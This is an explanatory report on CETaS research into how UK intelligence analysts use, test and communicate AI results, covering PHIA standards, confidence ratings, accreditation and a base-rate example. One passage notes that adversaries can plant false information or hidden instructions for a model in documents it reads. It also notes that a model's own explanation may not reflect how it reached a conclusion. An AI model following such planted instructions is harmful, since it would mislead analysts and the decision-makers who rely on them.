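# CETaS research on AI in UK intelligence analysis

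## What is CETaS, and how does UK intelligence assessment express doubt?

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a research centre within the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national body for AI and data science. It studies how new technology affects national security. Several of its publications since 2022 concern intelligence analysts, who tell ministers, officials and commanders what is probably happening in the world and how sure anyone can be about it.

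These analysts have far more data than they can read. Machine learning systems, including large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), can sort and summarise it quickly. They also make mistakes that are hard to spot, and a mistake can reach someone deciding whether to authorise military action. CETaS's researchers have asked where analysts should use these systems, when to trust them, and what to tell the decision-maker. British intelligence already had rules for expressing doubt, most of them a result of the Iraq war, and much of what CETaS proposes extends those rules to the output of machine learning systems.

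### Origins, money and standing in 2026

The Turing Institute launched CETaS in June 2022 to inform UK security policy through "evidence-based, interdisciplinary research", according to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). Paul Killworth, the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, endorsed it at the launch. The same year, the institute and MI5, the domestic security service, made their existing collaboration public, The Stack reported.

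Most of the institute's money comes from government, much of it through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's research funding body. The institute's Defence and Security Programme supported the centre's best-known study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), the assessment body at the centre of government, commissioned the study together with GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber agency.

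Defence used to be one of several interests at the Alan Turing Institute. When the Chancellor announced a £100 million investment, UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* listed health, the environment, and defence and national security as the areas it would serve. In July 2025, Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair asking for a change of direction. That September, Lord Vallance, a minister, described the aim as a shift to "national security, defence and sovereign capability", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The institute removed 78 projects from its portfolio, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

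Pressure on the Alan Turing Institute continued into 2026. A midterm review, which its funder UKRI summarised in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, found scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. George Williamson, who had run the government unit that builds devices for the intelligence agencies, became chief executive during the year and has made national resilience the main focus, according to Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*. By 30 November, a review had found "positive progress", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

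CETaS seems to have come through the refocusing well. National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks* listed it among the institute's existing defence and security centres at the time, and it kept publishing in 2026. Its subject, once one part of the institute's work, is now central to it. This may make CETaS less independent, because a centre whose host exists mainly to serve national security has less room to tell national security bodies things they would rather not hear. However, UKRI's reviewers also asked the institute to bring back external scientific scrutiny.

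### The studies, and who stood close to them

The publications that bear most directly on analysts are these:

- **December 2022:** *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta, on what analysts need before they can trust a machine learning system.
- **July 2023:** *Large Language Models and Intelligence Analysis*, a shorter article by Carter and an author who signs as Adam C.
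- **April 2024:** *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, by Hughes and colleagues, on how to present AI-derived findings to ministers and senior officials.
- **November 2024 and April 2025:** two studies of strategic warning, which means telling decision-makers about a coming crisis early enough for them to act.
- **January 2026:** a briefing paper by Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, on the supply of and demand for services that test whether AI systems are fit for use.

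Other recent CETaS output is wider in scope. *CETaS Outlook* (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, January 2026) picks out technology trends for the year, drawing on the centre's quarterly meetings with government and industry partners. An April 2026 report, described in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026), deals with where frontier AI might go next. Professional Security's *AI for intelligence analysis* covers a Turing-linked project at Cardiff University that aims to build AI tools for analysts, but nothing identifies the project as CETaS work.

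Several of the people and bodies behind these studies have a stake in the subject. JIO and GCHQ commissioned the 2024 report. The director of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee (the senior committee that oversees assessment) wrote its foreword, which calls it "groundbreaking". Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, commented on a draft. Adam C, co-author of the 2023 article, was GCHQ's chief data scientist. One of the recurring authors appears to run a company in human-machine teaming, the subject of the first study on the list.

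In the centre's 2024 report, however, Hughes and colleagues state that the opinions are their own and that the Turing Institute and other bodies do not necessarily share them. The UK government's news story *Alan Turing Institute*, of 23 April 2024, similarly described CETaS as independent, and Babuta, then its director, promised the intelligence community "independent, evidence-based research".

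That disclaimer covers the conclusions but not the choice of question. The 2024 question was how analysts should communicate AI-derived intelligence to decision-makers, which presupposes that there will be some to communicate. However, the authors told their sponsors to set up a formal accreditation programme with its own resources, which is not an especially convenient recommendation for a sponsor. Their closeness to the sponsors also let them interview serving analysts and put senior officials through a simulated crisis. Few outsiders could have done that, so the realistic alternative to a commissioned study was probably no study.

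### From a question to a decision

Hughes and colleagues describe the UK intelligence process as a cycle with four functions, using a diagram from Ministry of Defence doctrine. For example, a minister might want to know whether a foreign army's exercise is cover for an invasion.

1. **Tasking.** Government sets the requirement: find out what the army intends.
2. **Collection.** The intelligence agencies gather material. GCHQ might intercept communications, and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) might ask an agent.
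3. **All-source analysis and assessment.** Analysts weigh the secret reports together with everything else available, such as satellite images and local news, and add professional judgement.
4. **Dissemination.** The finished assessment goes to the decision-maker.

In practice the four stages run at the same time, and people at each stage talk to one another constantly. AI-enriched intelligence, CETaS's term for insights derived wholly or partly from machine learning, can enter at the second or third stage. An agency might use a classifier to pick a few hundred messages out of millions, or an assessment analyst might have a language model summarise a stack of reports. In either case, Hughes and colleagues hold the all-source analysts responsible for putting the AI result in context and passing on its limitations.

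JIO and Defence Intelligence both work at the third step. Defence Intelligence is the Ministry of Defence's intelligence organisation and produces all-source assessment for defence and the rest of government. None of the CETaS studies listed above was written for Defence Intelligence alone, but its analysts fall under the recommendations, which address the whole assessment community.

The 2024 report is less useful, though, to a defence analyst who supports a commander in the field or works from an ally's reporting than to a JIO analyst writing for the National Security Council. Hughes and colleagues covered only strategic decisions, such as those taken by a minister or senior civil servant, and left operational and tactical decisions for future research. They also excluded AI-enriched intelligence from allies.

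### What Iraq changed

The UK joined the invasion of Iraq in 2003 partly because of intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. Lord Butler's 2004 review of that intelligence found that several key judgements by the Joint Intelligence Committee did not properly reflect the limits of the evidence behind them. Doubts existed at lower levels, but too few were included in the written assessments. According to Hughes and colleagues, Butler wanted analysts to have access to a wide range of information, be open about how reliable their sources were, separate fact from interpretation and speculation, and work in a culture that welcomed challenge.

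Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, covered the whole of Britain's involvement in the war, a much wider remit than Butler's. On intelligence, it repeated much of what Butler had found but put more emphasis on the people who read assessments. It said ministers had to debate grave decisions collectively and understand how robust the evidence was. An analyst can state every caveat correctly and still fail if the decision-maker doesn't understand what the caveats mean. Much of the 2024 CETaS report is about how well decision-makers understand them.

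The government responded to Butler by creating the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office that sets standards and training for analysts across departments. A civil service profession for intelligence analysis followed in 2013. Its members who do all-source assessment must follow PHIA's standards whatever their department or subject, according to the UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*. The same rules therefore apply in both JIO and Defence Intelligence.

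There are eight of these rules. The current text is the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), dated 24 March 2025. Analysis must be:

- **Independent:** free from political or other outside influence. Analysts must resist pressure to shape a judgement, including pressure they only perceive.
- **Clear:** coherent, with the key judgements easy to find. Analysts must separate judgements that rest on information from those that rest only on assumptions, and explain any change from earlier assessments.
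- **Comprehensive:** based on all available and relevant sources, with important gaps identified.
- **Auditable:** backed by a fully referenced version that the analysts keep, including evidence that cuts against the judgement.
- **Relevant:** an answer to the question the customer asked.
- **Rigorous:** logical, with a systematic comparison of rival hypotheses where uncertainty is high.
- **Objective:** alert to the analyst's own assumptions and biases. A judgement must be falsifiable, so it needs a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe.
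- **Timely:** ready while the customer can still use it.

PHIA did not write any of this specifically for AI, but it readily applies. Analysts have a reason to use machines that can read what people cannot, because their work should be "comprehensive". But it should also be "auditable", which is a reason for caution, since an analyst may be unable to reconstruct how an opaque model reached its answer.

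### Likelihood and confidence

The standards require analysts to use a common vocabulary for probability, the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), also published on 24 March 2025, gives seven ranges:

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
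| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts write the phrase instead of a figure because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and "55%" would look more precise than it is. PHIA drew on academic research to pick phrases whose probability ranges match what an average reader takes them to mean. The Yardstick is also meant to stop analysts from writing sentences such as "if X happens, Y might follow", which sound like judgements without committing anyone to one.

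The table has no term for certain or impossible events. It also leaves gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who thinks the odds are exactly even has no phrase to use and must lean one way or explain the position in other words.

The second instrument, the Analytical Confidence Rating (AnCR), describes the foundations of a judgement and can be high, moderate or low. Analysts reach it with a PHIA evaluation tool that covers the information base (what sources there are), analytical rigour (how carefully the analysts examined them), and complexity and volatility (how complicated the subject is and how fast it is changing). A short statement with the rating explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

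This invented assessment gives both a probability and a confidence level: "It is highly likely that the northern brigade will cross the border within 30 days, but our analytical confidence is low." "Highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. Low confidence means the estimate has a weak basis, perhaps because it relies on a single human source and the situation changes daily, so one new report could change it substantially. Conversely, analysts with excellent sources inside a stable government might say with high confidence that there is only a remote chance of an attack.

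A minister who confuses probability with confidence will hear "low confidence" as "probably won't happen". AI adds another figure that can be confused with them. If an image classifier gives a score of 0.9 that a photograph shows a missile launcher, the score applies only to the photograph. The analyst still has to work out how likely it is that anyone will fire the missile and how well founded the whole assessment is.

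## Which parts of an analyst's work can AI do, and when should the analyst trust it?

Knack, Carter and Babuta concluded in their 2022 report on human-machine teaming that machine learning helps intelligence analysts most when they have more material than they can read and must decide what to read first. Human-machine teaming means giving people and AI systems the parts of the analysis that each does better. The researchers drew on consultations with stakeholders, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*. Consultations can reveal what analysts want and worry about, but they can't show that a tool improves analysis.

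### Sorting, and how far to rely on it

AI is well suited to sorting material by priority because an analyst still reads whatever it ranks highest and can discard anything irrelevant. The danger is that it may rank important material so low that nobody reads it.

To estimate how many important messages a filter misses, analysts need to check a sample of what it rejects. Suppose a filter picks 1,000 messages out of a million, and analysts find that 600 of them matter. They then read a random 1,000 of the 999,000 rejected messages and find one that matters. If that rate holds throughout, the filter discarded about 1,000 important messages, more than it found. A single message is weak evidence for such an estimate, so the analysts would want a bigger sample.

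Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is for the task. In this example, the analysts can trust the filter to supply good leads but shouldn't trust it when it finds nothing. In 2022, Knack described the difficulty as giving users the right amount of technical information about a model's performance, so that they keep "the appropriate level of trust in the system".

Most of the 2022 recommendations aim at that balance:

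- **Fit explanations to the reader.** Technical explanations of machine learning tended to be mathematical. A data scientist may want error rates, while an analyst may want to know which words caused the system to flag a message, and an oversight body may want to know whose data it processed.
- **Bring analysts into prototyping and testing.** They should try out both the model and the screens through which they will use it, and developers should build it into the tools analysts already have.
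- **Standardise the vocabulary.** People who mean different things by "accuracy" or "confidence" will misjudge a system even if its documentation is correct.
- **Offer data science as a support service.** An analyst can then call on a specialist without having to become one.
- **Design for the whole system, including the law.** Developers have to take account of existing policies and legal authorisations from the start.

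CETaS (2023) later addressed the legal point with a framework for assessing how far an activity intrudes on people's privacy, particularly when it involves automated processes. The framework supplements the existing authorisation procedures.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, gives similar advice about involving analysts, based on its own work with them. According to Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), some analysts felt they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". When analysts can't see how a system reached an answer, they trust it less and work more slowly, and expensive systems that nobody trusts end up abandoned.

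### The language models of 2023 and 2026

Carter and Adam C turned to large language models in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Their article, a version of which appears as techUK's *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, proposed five uses:

- **Office work**, such as proofreading emails and automating repetitive tasks.
- **Software development and cybersecurity**, with people studying the generated code for vulnerabilities.
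- **Early drafts of intelligence reports.**
- **Knowledge search**, which means extracting facts from huge collections of documents, tracking how those facts change and identifying the most influential people and organisations.
- **Text analysis**, in which an analyst asks for a summary and then questions the model about particular themes.

They thought knowledge search could change analysts' work the most. They were less enthusiastic about drafting, and compared a model to an "extremely junior analyst" whose work needs supervision and heavy revision. They did not expect anyone to trust a model with finished reports for the foreseeable future.

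That was a fair description of the models available then, but it is now out of date. Carter and Adam C set out several improvements that intelligence work would need, and developers have since made some of them.

Models in 2023 could draw only on their training data, so the authors wanted a way to update them live. They saw promise in retraining smaller models on specialised material. The solution that spread was retrieval, in which software finds documents relevant to a user's question and passes them to the model with the question. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force research question, describes models with retrieval as "exceptionally good" at quick overviews of long documents. The remaining obstacle for intelligence work is more about access to documents than about the model, which can't retrieve a report from a network it isn't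 connected to. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) points to the old problem of combining data that different systems hold at different security classifications.

Complex reasoning has improved at least as much. Models in 2026 can work through long, multi-step problems and interpret images as well as text. Carter and Adam C thought this might require hybrid systems that combine neural networks with formal logic, but general-purpose language models developed these abilities largely without them.

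Models now partly meet the need for verifiable sources. They routinely attach references that an analyst can open, but a real document can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, so somebody has to check. The US Air Force unit behind the Air University question asks how anyone can verify that a model's summaries are traceable to their sources. Carter and Adam C also wanted analysts to be able to ask why a model reached a conclusion. A 2026 model will readily generate an explanation, but that explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached the conclusion.

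Protecting AI systems from tampering remains an unsolved problem. An adversary who expects a machine to read a document can plant false information or hidden instructions for the model in it. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation. This matters more in intelligence than in most office work because much of the material comes from people who want to deceive the reader.

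The comparison with a junior analyst now understates what models can do, but the advice to supervise them still holds. In 2023 a good reason to supervise them was that they drafted badly, but by 2026 the better reason is that a tired reader will see very little sign of where a fluent, well-referenced draft is wrong.

### Does refusing AI breach the standards?

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues recommended AI and also argued that analysts who refuse to use it may be breaking their own profession's rules. PHIA's standards require comprehensive analysis, and AI can find patterns in large volumes of data that people would miss, so an assessment body that rejects AI will overlook things it had a duty to find.

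This argument is conditional in the body of the report, where refusing available tools breaches the standard if someone can demonstrate that AI provides insights that other methods would not. The executive summary leaves out this condition and moves straight from AI's capacity to process data to the risk of a breach. The UK government was blunter still when it announced the report, saying that AI "must be viewed as a valuable tool".

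Under the standard, analysts should use all available and relevant sources and identify important gaps. The broad version doesn't follow from this, because analysts who have read only a tenth of a captured archive, and say so, have arguably complied. But that defence gets weaker as the tools improve, because leaving the rest unsearched starts to look like a choice if a machine could search it in an afternoon.

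The conditional version is sound, but someone has to show that the condition is met. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year. Ellison expects the cost of introducing and maintaining the systems, and of training people to use them, to reduce any such saving substantially. Saving time also does not necessarily give analysts more insight. Dstl tried to measure the effect of AI on analysis with structured experiments and found them less helpful than it had hoped. Analysts rarely learn what would have happened if someone had made a different decision, and the military has few people available for controlled tests.

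As of 2026, AI fairly clearly meets the condition for searching or translating collections of text too large for any team to read in time. It is much harder to show that AI adds insight into what a foreign leader intends. An assessment body therefore has to make the coverage argument separately for each kind of task.

Hughes and colleagues also describe how AI can make the standards harder to meet, including the one they base their argument on. A system tuned to familiar data may keep searching the same kinds of data and miss relevant information elsewhere, so a tool that analysts adopt to widen their coverage could narrow it.

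AI analysis can also be hard to audit, because a model may blend reliable and unreliable sources into one answer without letting the analyst see which source supports which part. If that answer then goes into a second model, errors can build up. A biased model can even influence what data is collected next, so that it receives more data with the same bias and becomes more confident.

An analyst who corroborates every AI output by hand may lose all the time the system saved. Dstl accepts that AI can shorten some decisions from weeks to minutes, but expects people to spend some of the time saved working out why the system answered as it did.

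AI can also reinforce the analyst's own biases. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system trained on past military intelligence. It might repeat old assessments instead of examining the present situation, and so overestimate or underestimate a threat. The output would look like independent confirmation to an analyst who already holds the traditional view, even though it came from the same old reports.

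Hughes and colleagues don't estimate how often any of this happens, and they acknowledge that human analysts share some of these weaknesses. They cite a 2022 study in which machine learning models degraded over time in 91% of cases, as new data diverged from the data they were trained on. A system that was trustworthy when an organisation bought it may therefore no longer be so two years later.

### Work an analyst can check

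Hughes and colleagues advise analysts not to use an opaque model where an explainable method would fully answer the question. Where no explainable method would, it helps to distinguish between outputs that AI facilitates and outputs that AI generates, as Ellison (2026) does in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*.

AI-facilitated work is what analysts could have done themselves, given enough time. If a system transcribes 200 hours of intercepted calls, an analyst can check a few of the transcripts against the recordings. AI-generated work is beyond what an analyst could do unaided. For example, a model might find a faint statistical link between cargo movements and missile tests that nobody could reproduce by hand. For this kind of work, Ellison wants the analyst to ask whether the tool suits the question, whether its training data resembles the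 present case, and what the output represents. An output that describes past cases, for instance, does not establish what caused them.

The answers to these questions will sometimes rule AI out. Many intelligence problems concern events with no real precedent, so the comparable data a model needs may not exist.

Language models blur Ellison's distinction. People could in principle summarise 10,000 documents, but no team ever will, so the analyst can only spot-check the model's summary. Spot checks are good at finding false statements in a summary but poor at finding important documents it left out. They also require analysts who can do the work unaided, and Dover warns that relying on machines may deskill analysts even as their job shifts towards catching the machines' errors. An organisation that wants its analysts to check AI will probably have to keep giving them some work to do without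 it.

### Who tests the systems?

Individual analysts can't test a model from scratch before every assessment, so Hughes and colleagues proposed a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis. A system would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of its known biases and what its developers had done about them. PHIA would help write the requirements, and technical authorities in the intelligence community and elsewhere in government would supply the testing expertise.

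The programme would accredit each organisation's way of testing a system on its own problem, rather than certify the system for every purpose. Even if a speech-to-text model passed the central requirements, for instance, Defence Intelligence would still have to test whether it could transcribe soldiers shouting in a regional dialect over a bad radio link. This division of labour seems right because reliability depends heavily on the task, but it costs more than a single central approval because every organisation needs people who can run the tests.

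According to Hughes and colleagues, the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for its AI systems in 2024. The intelligence agencies did have their own detailed policies.

In January 2026, CETaS published a briefing paper on the market for assurance, the testing and documentation that show a system is fit for a stated use. Karner, Knack and colleagues carried out 15 interviews with government and industry between August and October 2025, and found that practice differed greatly between organisations. One interviewee thought assurance in national security was "generally done well", mostly in-house. The agencies use model cards, which are standard records of what a model is for, what data it learned from and where it fails. GCHQ has published Bailo, the software it uses to manage these cards, in which each card goes through a technical review and a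 policy review.

Defence was further behind. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in testing generally, but described AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". The armed forces and the ministry lack technical staff and secure computing. One interviewee said colleagues regarded assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". Several interviewees called outside suppliers "critical", but nobody certifies those suppliers, so buyers without the expertise to test an AI system also struggle to judge the companies offering to do it.

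Karner and colleagues found no authoritative, independent body that could inspect and approve AI systems for defence and security, and they describe no accreditation programme like the one CETaS proposed in 2024. The science and technology department was developing a professional certification scheme, but it would cover people who assure AI, not AI systems themselves. One interviewee suggested that government set the thresholds, contractors test systems against them, and government then validate the results. This would keep much of the 2024 design while easing the staff shortage.

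The paper's favourable view of outside suppliers deserves some scepticism, because its stated purpose was to grow the assurance market and its funding came from an Imperial College centre that studies how to make British industries more competitive. Its account of weaknesses inside Defence is more persuasive, since much of it came from government interviewees describing their own side.

### Training, and the position of Defence Intelligence

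Testing a system won't help much if the analyst misreads its output. Hughes and colleagues recommended that the UK Intelligence Assessment Academy carry out a training needs analysis to work out what new and existing analysts must learn, then develop the training with the assessment bodies. Analysts would learn to challenge models as well as operate them, and could experiment in simulations where mistakes do no harm.

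Two years later, Ellison argued that most analysts still get little training in what AI outputs represent, and that all of them should have basic AI literacy, though they need not learn to build or run the tools. Ellison would not leave judging the tools to technical colleagues, because specialists may have an interest in overselling their systems and their training often neglects whether a tool suits the problem. The case for training rests mainly on three published reviews of AI in intelligence and human-AI teaming. It is a reasonable argument about what analysts ought to know, but it isn't based on a measurement of what British analysts already know.

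Ministry of Defence policy assumes that analysts will use AI. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024), a paper on military decision-making, calls the increasing use of human-machine teaming "inevitable, necessary, and desirable". Like the coverage argument, it starts from the premise that data arrives faster than people can absorb it. Dstl's 2023 guidance is more useful for choosing a tool. It advises teams to let users help define success, to ask who produced the data and why, and to test systems on real, messy problems.

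The ministry has since introduced JSP 936, a policy on dependable AI that sets requirements across Defence, along with an AI Practitioner's Handbook. The people Karner and colleagues interviewed found JSP 936 a useful basis for discussion but wanted more detail. The ministry has also added Responsible AI Senior Officers, who help each part of Defence work out its own approach to assurance. In November 2025 it announced a Model Arena, run by the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, where suppliers compete to demonstrate their models on defence tasks. The arena can help buyers compare models, though it is less suited to testing AI that forms part of a larger system.

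Analysts at Defence Intelligence have this guidance as well as PHIA's standards. How much they already rely on AI is harder to establish, because Hughes and colleagues left the maturity of AI use in the assessment community out of their unclassified report, and Karner and colleagues assessed Defence as a whole. Defence Intelligence may well be ahead of the Defence average, because it works alongside agencies with years of experience in assurance and could adopt GCHQ's published tools. But Karner and colleagues' interviewees complained that organisations across defence and security often don't know what their peers have already worked out.

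## How should doubt about an AI result reach a minister?

An analyst who knows how far to trust an AI result still has to explain that to a minister with little time to read. Hughes and colleagues studied this problem between June 2023 and January 2024. They reviewed existing research, consulted a few outside experts, and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise, a simulated crisis that participants talk through, with 16 senior officials from across government.

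### What senior officials did with an AI result

In the exercise, which was about election security, the officials received assessments supposedly based on a machine learning classifier, a system that sorts items into categories. The researchers had invented the classifier and its results, but such a system was technically plausible. They wanted to know how much technical detail decision-makers need before they will act on an AI result when the stakes are high.

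The officials questioned the AI results much harder than they normally questioned other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from interpretable sources. A minority also wanted to know how the developers had trained and evaluated the model and where it had been used before. The officials generally trusted AI more to detect an event than to establish its cause. They thought an AI result could prompt an investigation but could not justify high-stakes action by itself.

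Officials with technical expertise led the conversation, and the others could not take part in some of it. One participant, who admitted knowing very little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". This is a worse problem than scepticism, because ministers can't hold the collective debate Chilcot wanted if some of them can't follow the evidence.

The exercise ran one scenario with 16 people and tested a classifier, not a language model. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were observing them. People being watched by AI researchers have an obvious reason to ask searching questions about AI. The researchers describe no comparison group that received the same intelligence from a human source, so the extra scrutiny is measured only against what people thought was normal. The preference for events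 over causes is unsurprising, since a classifier sorts things and does not explain them. Because the report is unclassified, readers can't compare the fictitious system with those that analysts use.

The gap in technical knowledge is probably the most reliable finding, because it fits evidence from a real crisis. The Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with key terms, statistics and charts. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, said that advisers elsewhere in Europe had similar complaints about their own leaders. Distrust may have changed more than the knowledge gap since January 2024, as officials have become used to much more capable AI.

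### From many measurements to one rating

One interviewee thought that a report had "gone wrong" if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. Hughes and colleagues try to preserve that ideal by simplifying the technical information at each stage on its way to the minister. They call this "dimensionality reduction", and it has four steps:

1. The analyst receives several measurements of the model's performance. They might include its error rates, its precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and its recall (the share of true cases that it finds). Precision and recall change with the threshold, which is how sure the model must be before it flags something. The analyst also learns where the model and its training data came from.
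2. The analyst reduces all this to two qualities: the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. The analyst combines accuracy and consistency into one "statistical confidence" rating, which expresses the overall uncertainty about the model's output.
4. That rating helps the analyst choose a phrase from the Probability Yardstick and write the statement that goes with the Analytical Confidence Rating (AnCR).

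This approach is attractive because ministers don't have to learn a new scale. Analysts already do something similar with human sources, giving ministers a judgement about an agent's reporting instead of the agent's whole file.

However, Hughes and colleagues do not give a formula for the third step, so two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether a very accurate but erratic model deserves a better rating than a steady but less accurate one. A research note from the US National Intelligence University reports that existing confidence levels confuse analysts and readers, partly because organisations define them differently. Critics cited in the note also think the levels convey false precision. A new rating would need a tight definition to avoid the same problems.

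An analyst might also count the same doubt twice, by lowering a judgement from "highly likely" to "likely" because the model is erratic and then lowering the AnCR for the same reason. The minister would see two warnings that seem separate but come from the same weakness.

### What the single rating would hide

The most serious difficulty is the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among the items examined. It strongly affects how likely a flag is to be correct, but it is not a property of the model.

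In this invented example, which is not from the CETaS study, a classifier searches 10,000 social media accounts for ones that a foreign state secretly runs. It catches 90% of the state-run accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

Suppose that 100 of the accounts are state-run. The classifier flags 90 of them, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine accounts, so only 90 of its 585 flags (15%) are right. If 3,000 accounts are state-run, the same classifier flags 2,700 of them and 350 of the 7,000 genuine accounts, so 89% of its flags are right.

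| | 100 state-run accounts | 3,000 state-run accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts classified correctly | 95% | 93.5% |
| Accounts flagged | 585 | 3,050 |
| Flags that are right | 90 (15%) | 2,700 (89%) |
| Yardstick phrase for "this flagged account is state-run" | Highly unlikely | Highly likely |

The classifier's overall accuracy is slightly higher when most of its flags are wrong. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate if only 100 accounts were state-run. The consistency score would not distinguish the two situations either, because in both the classifier catches 90% of state-run accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A rating built from accuracy and consistency would therefore be nearly the same in both, although the correct phrase changes from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely".

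Precision, the share of flags that are correct, should reveal the difference, but only if someone measures it on data with a realistic proportion of state-run accounts. If the developers tested the classifier on equal numbers of state-run and genuine accounts, about 95% of its flags would have been correct. That figure would badly mislead an analyst looking for 100 state-run accounts among 10,000.

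A minister would probably care less about any one account than about whether a foreign state is interfering at all. The 585 flags are not strong evidence of interference, because a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of genuine accounts would produce about 500 flags even if no state-run accounts existed. With a false-alarm rate of 5.85%, it would produce all 585. The officials in the exercise were right to want corroboration before acting on this kind of evidence.

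Hughes and colleagues allow analysts to deal with this. Their rating only contributes to the choice of Yardstick phrase, and they hold the analyst responsible for understanding the error rates. An analyst could have colleagues investigate a random 100 of the flagged accounts by other means. Finding about 15 state-run accounts would suggest a very different judgement from finding about 89. Guidance on the rating should require this check, or some other estimate of the base rate, before the analyst picks a phrase.

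The researchers also recommend presenting technical information in layers. Everyone would get an assessment that a non-technical reader can understand, and those who wanted more could request a technical annex on the system's performance and limitations. In the invented example, the annex could contain the table above and show how the result changes with the base rate. An expert giving a briefing could simply say, "We expect about 90 of these 585 accounts to be state-run."

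An official who feels too ignorant about AI to make a decision may also be reluctant to request an annex that is only available on request. The main assessment should therefore include the correction for the base rate, and the annex can show the working.

### When should an assessment mention AI?

Hughes and colleagues would let the decision to disclose AI use depend on the context and on how much the AI result influenced the final judgement, rather than have analysts label every use. Mentioning AI could clutter the assessment if an analyst used it only to help corroborate a source. The case for telling the decision-maker is much stronger when an error in the AI output could invalidate the assessment.

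Research participants generally agreed that most finished assessments would need only a statement that AI had played a part, because analysts would already have taken the model's limitations into account. One interviewee also warned that describing a tool in detail could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and discard other sources. However, the researchers thought that widespread scepticism about AI might make more detail necessary.

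It would be better to tell a minister what the AI did and what would change if it were wrong than to say only that AI played a part. An analyst could write, "This judgement depends on a classifier's identification of 585 accounts, most of which we expect to be genuine." A bare statement that AI played a part seems the least useful option, because it could provoke the scrutiny that the officials showed in the exercise without giving them anything to examine. If the judgement would stand without the AI result, the analyst can leave the details in the audit record.

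The current rules partly support this approach. Under the UK government's analytical standards of March 2025, analysts should record their methods but "may" refer to them in the assessment. They should also tell readers which sources matter most to the key judgements. That requirement arguably covers an AI result that supports a whole judgement, but the standards do not settle the matter. Hughes and colleagues wanted PHIA to settle it with guidance that set a threshold for disclosure and standard terms for AI's limitations.

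Without such a threshold, analysts who believe in a finding may not mention that AI contributed to it, because ministers might discount it for that reason.

### Briefings, training and trust

Two of the recommendations concern decision-makers. Ministers, senior officials and their staff would receive basic training in how AI works and how organisations test it. They could also attend short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings where a decision depended on AI-enriched intelligence. The JIO and the National Security Secretariat, which supports the National Security Council, would organise the briefings and draw on the government's network of scientific advisers.

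The briefings respond to the exercise, in which participants considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room and some wanted expert advice beforehand. One said they could not make a policy decision without it. A briefing would let less technical officials ask basic questions before the meeting, where better-informed colleagues might steer the discussion. Making it optional helps officials with busy diaries, but those who most need it may not attend.

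The purpose of the training is more debatable. Hughes and colleagues say it should "build their trust" in assessments informed by AI. The government's news story, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, used similar language. If the aim is to increase trust, a course could succeed by making ministers more willing to accept bad results. In the invented example, well-trained ministers should trust a flag much less when 100 accounts are state-run than when 3,000 are.

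There is a good case for raising trust in AI above its level in the exercise. An official who can't decide anything because the evidence involves AI will sometimes fail to act on a sound warning. Hughes and colleagues point to research across many fields in which statistical tools reliably improved human decisions, so rejecting these tools can lead to worse ones. The training would also cover testing, and the researchers say elsewhere that decision-makers must learn to factor AI's uncertainty into their choices, so they clearly did not intend ministers to trust AI uncritically.

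They also recognise that decision-makers can trust AI too much or too little. One might keep believing an early AI prediction of an attack after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. Another might dismiss a good system because a different one's failure was recently in the news.

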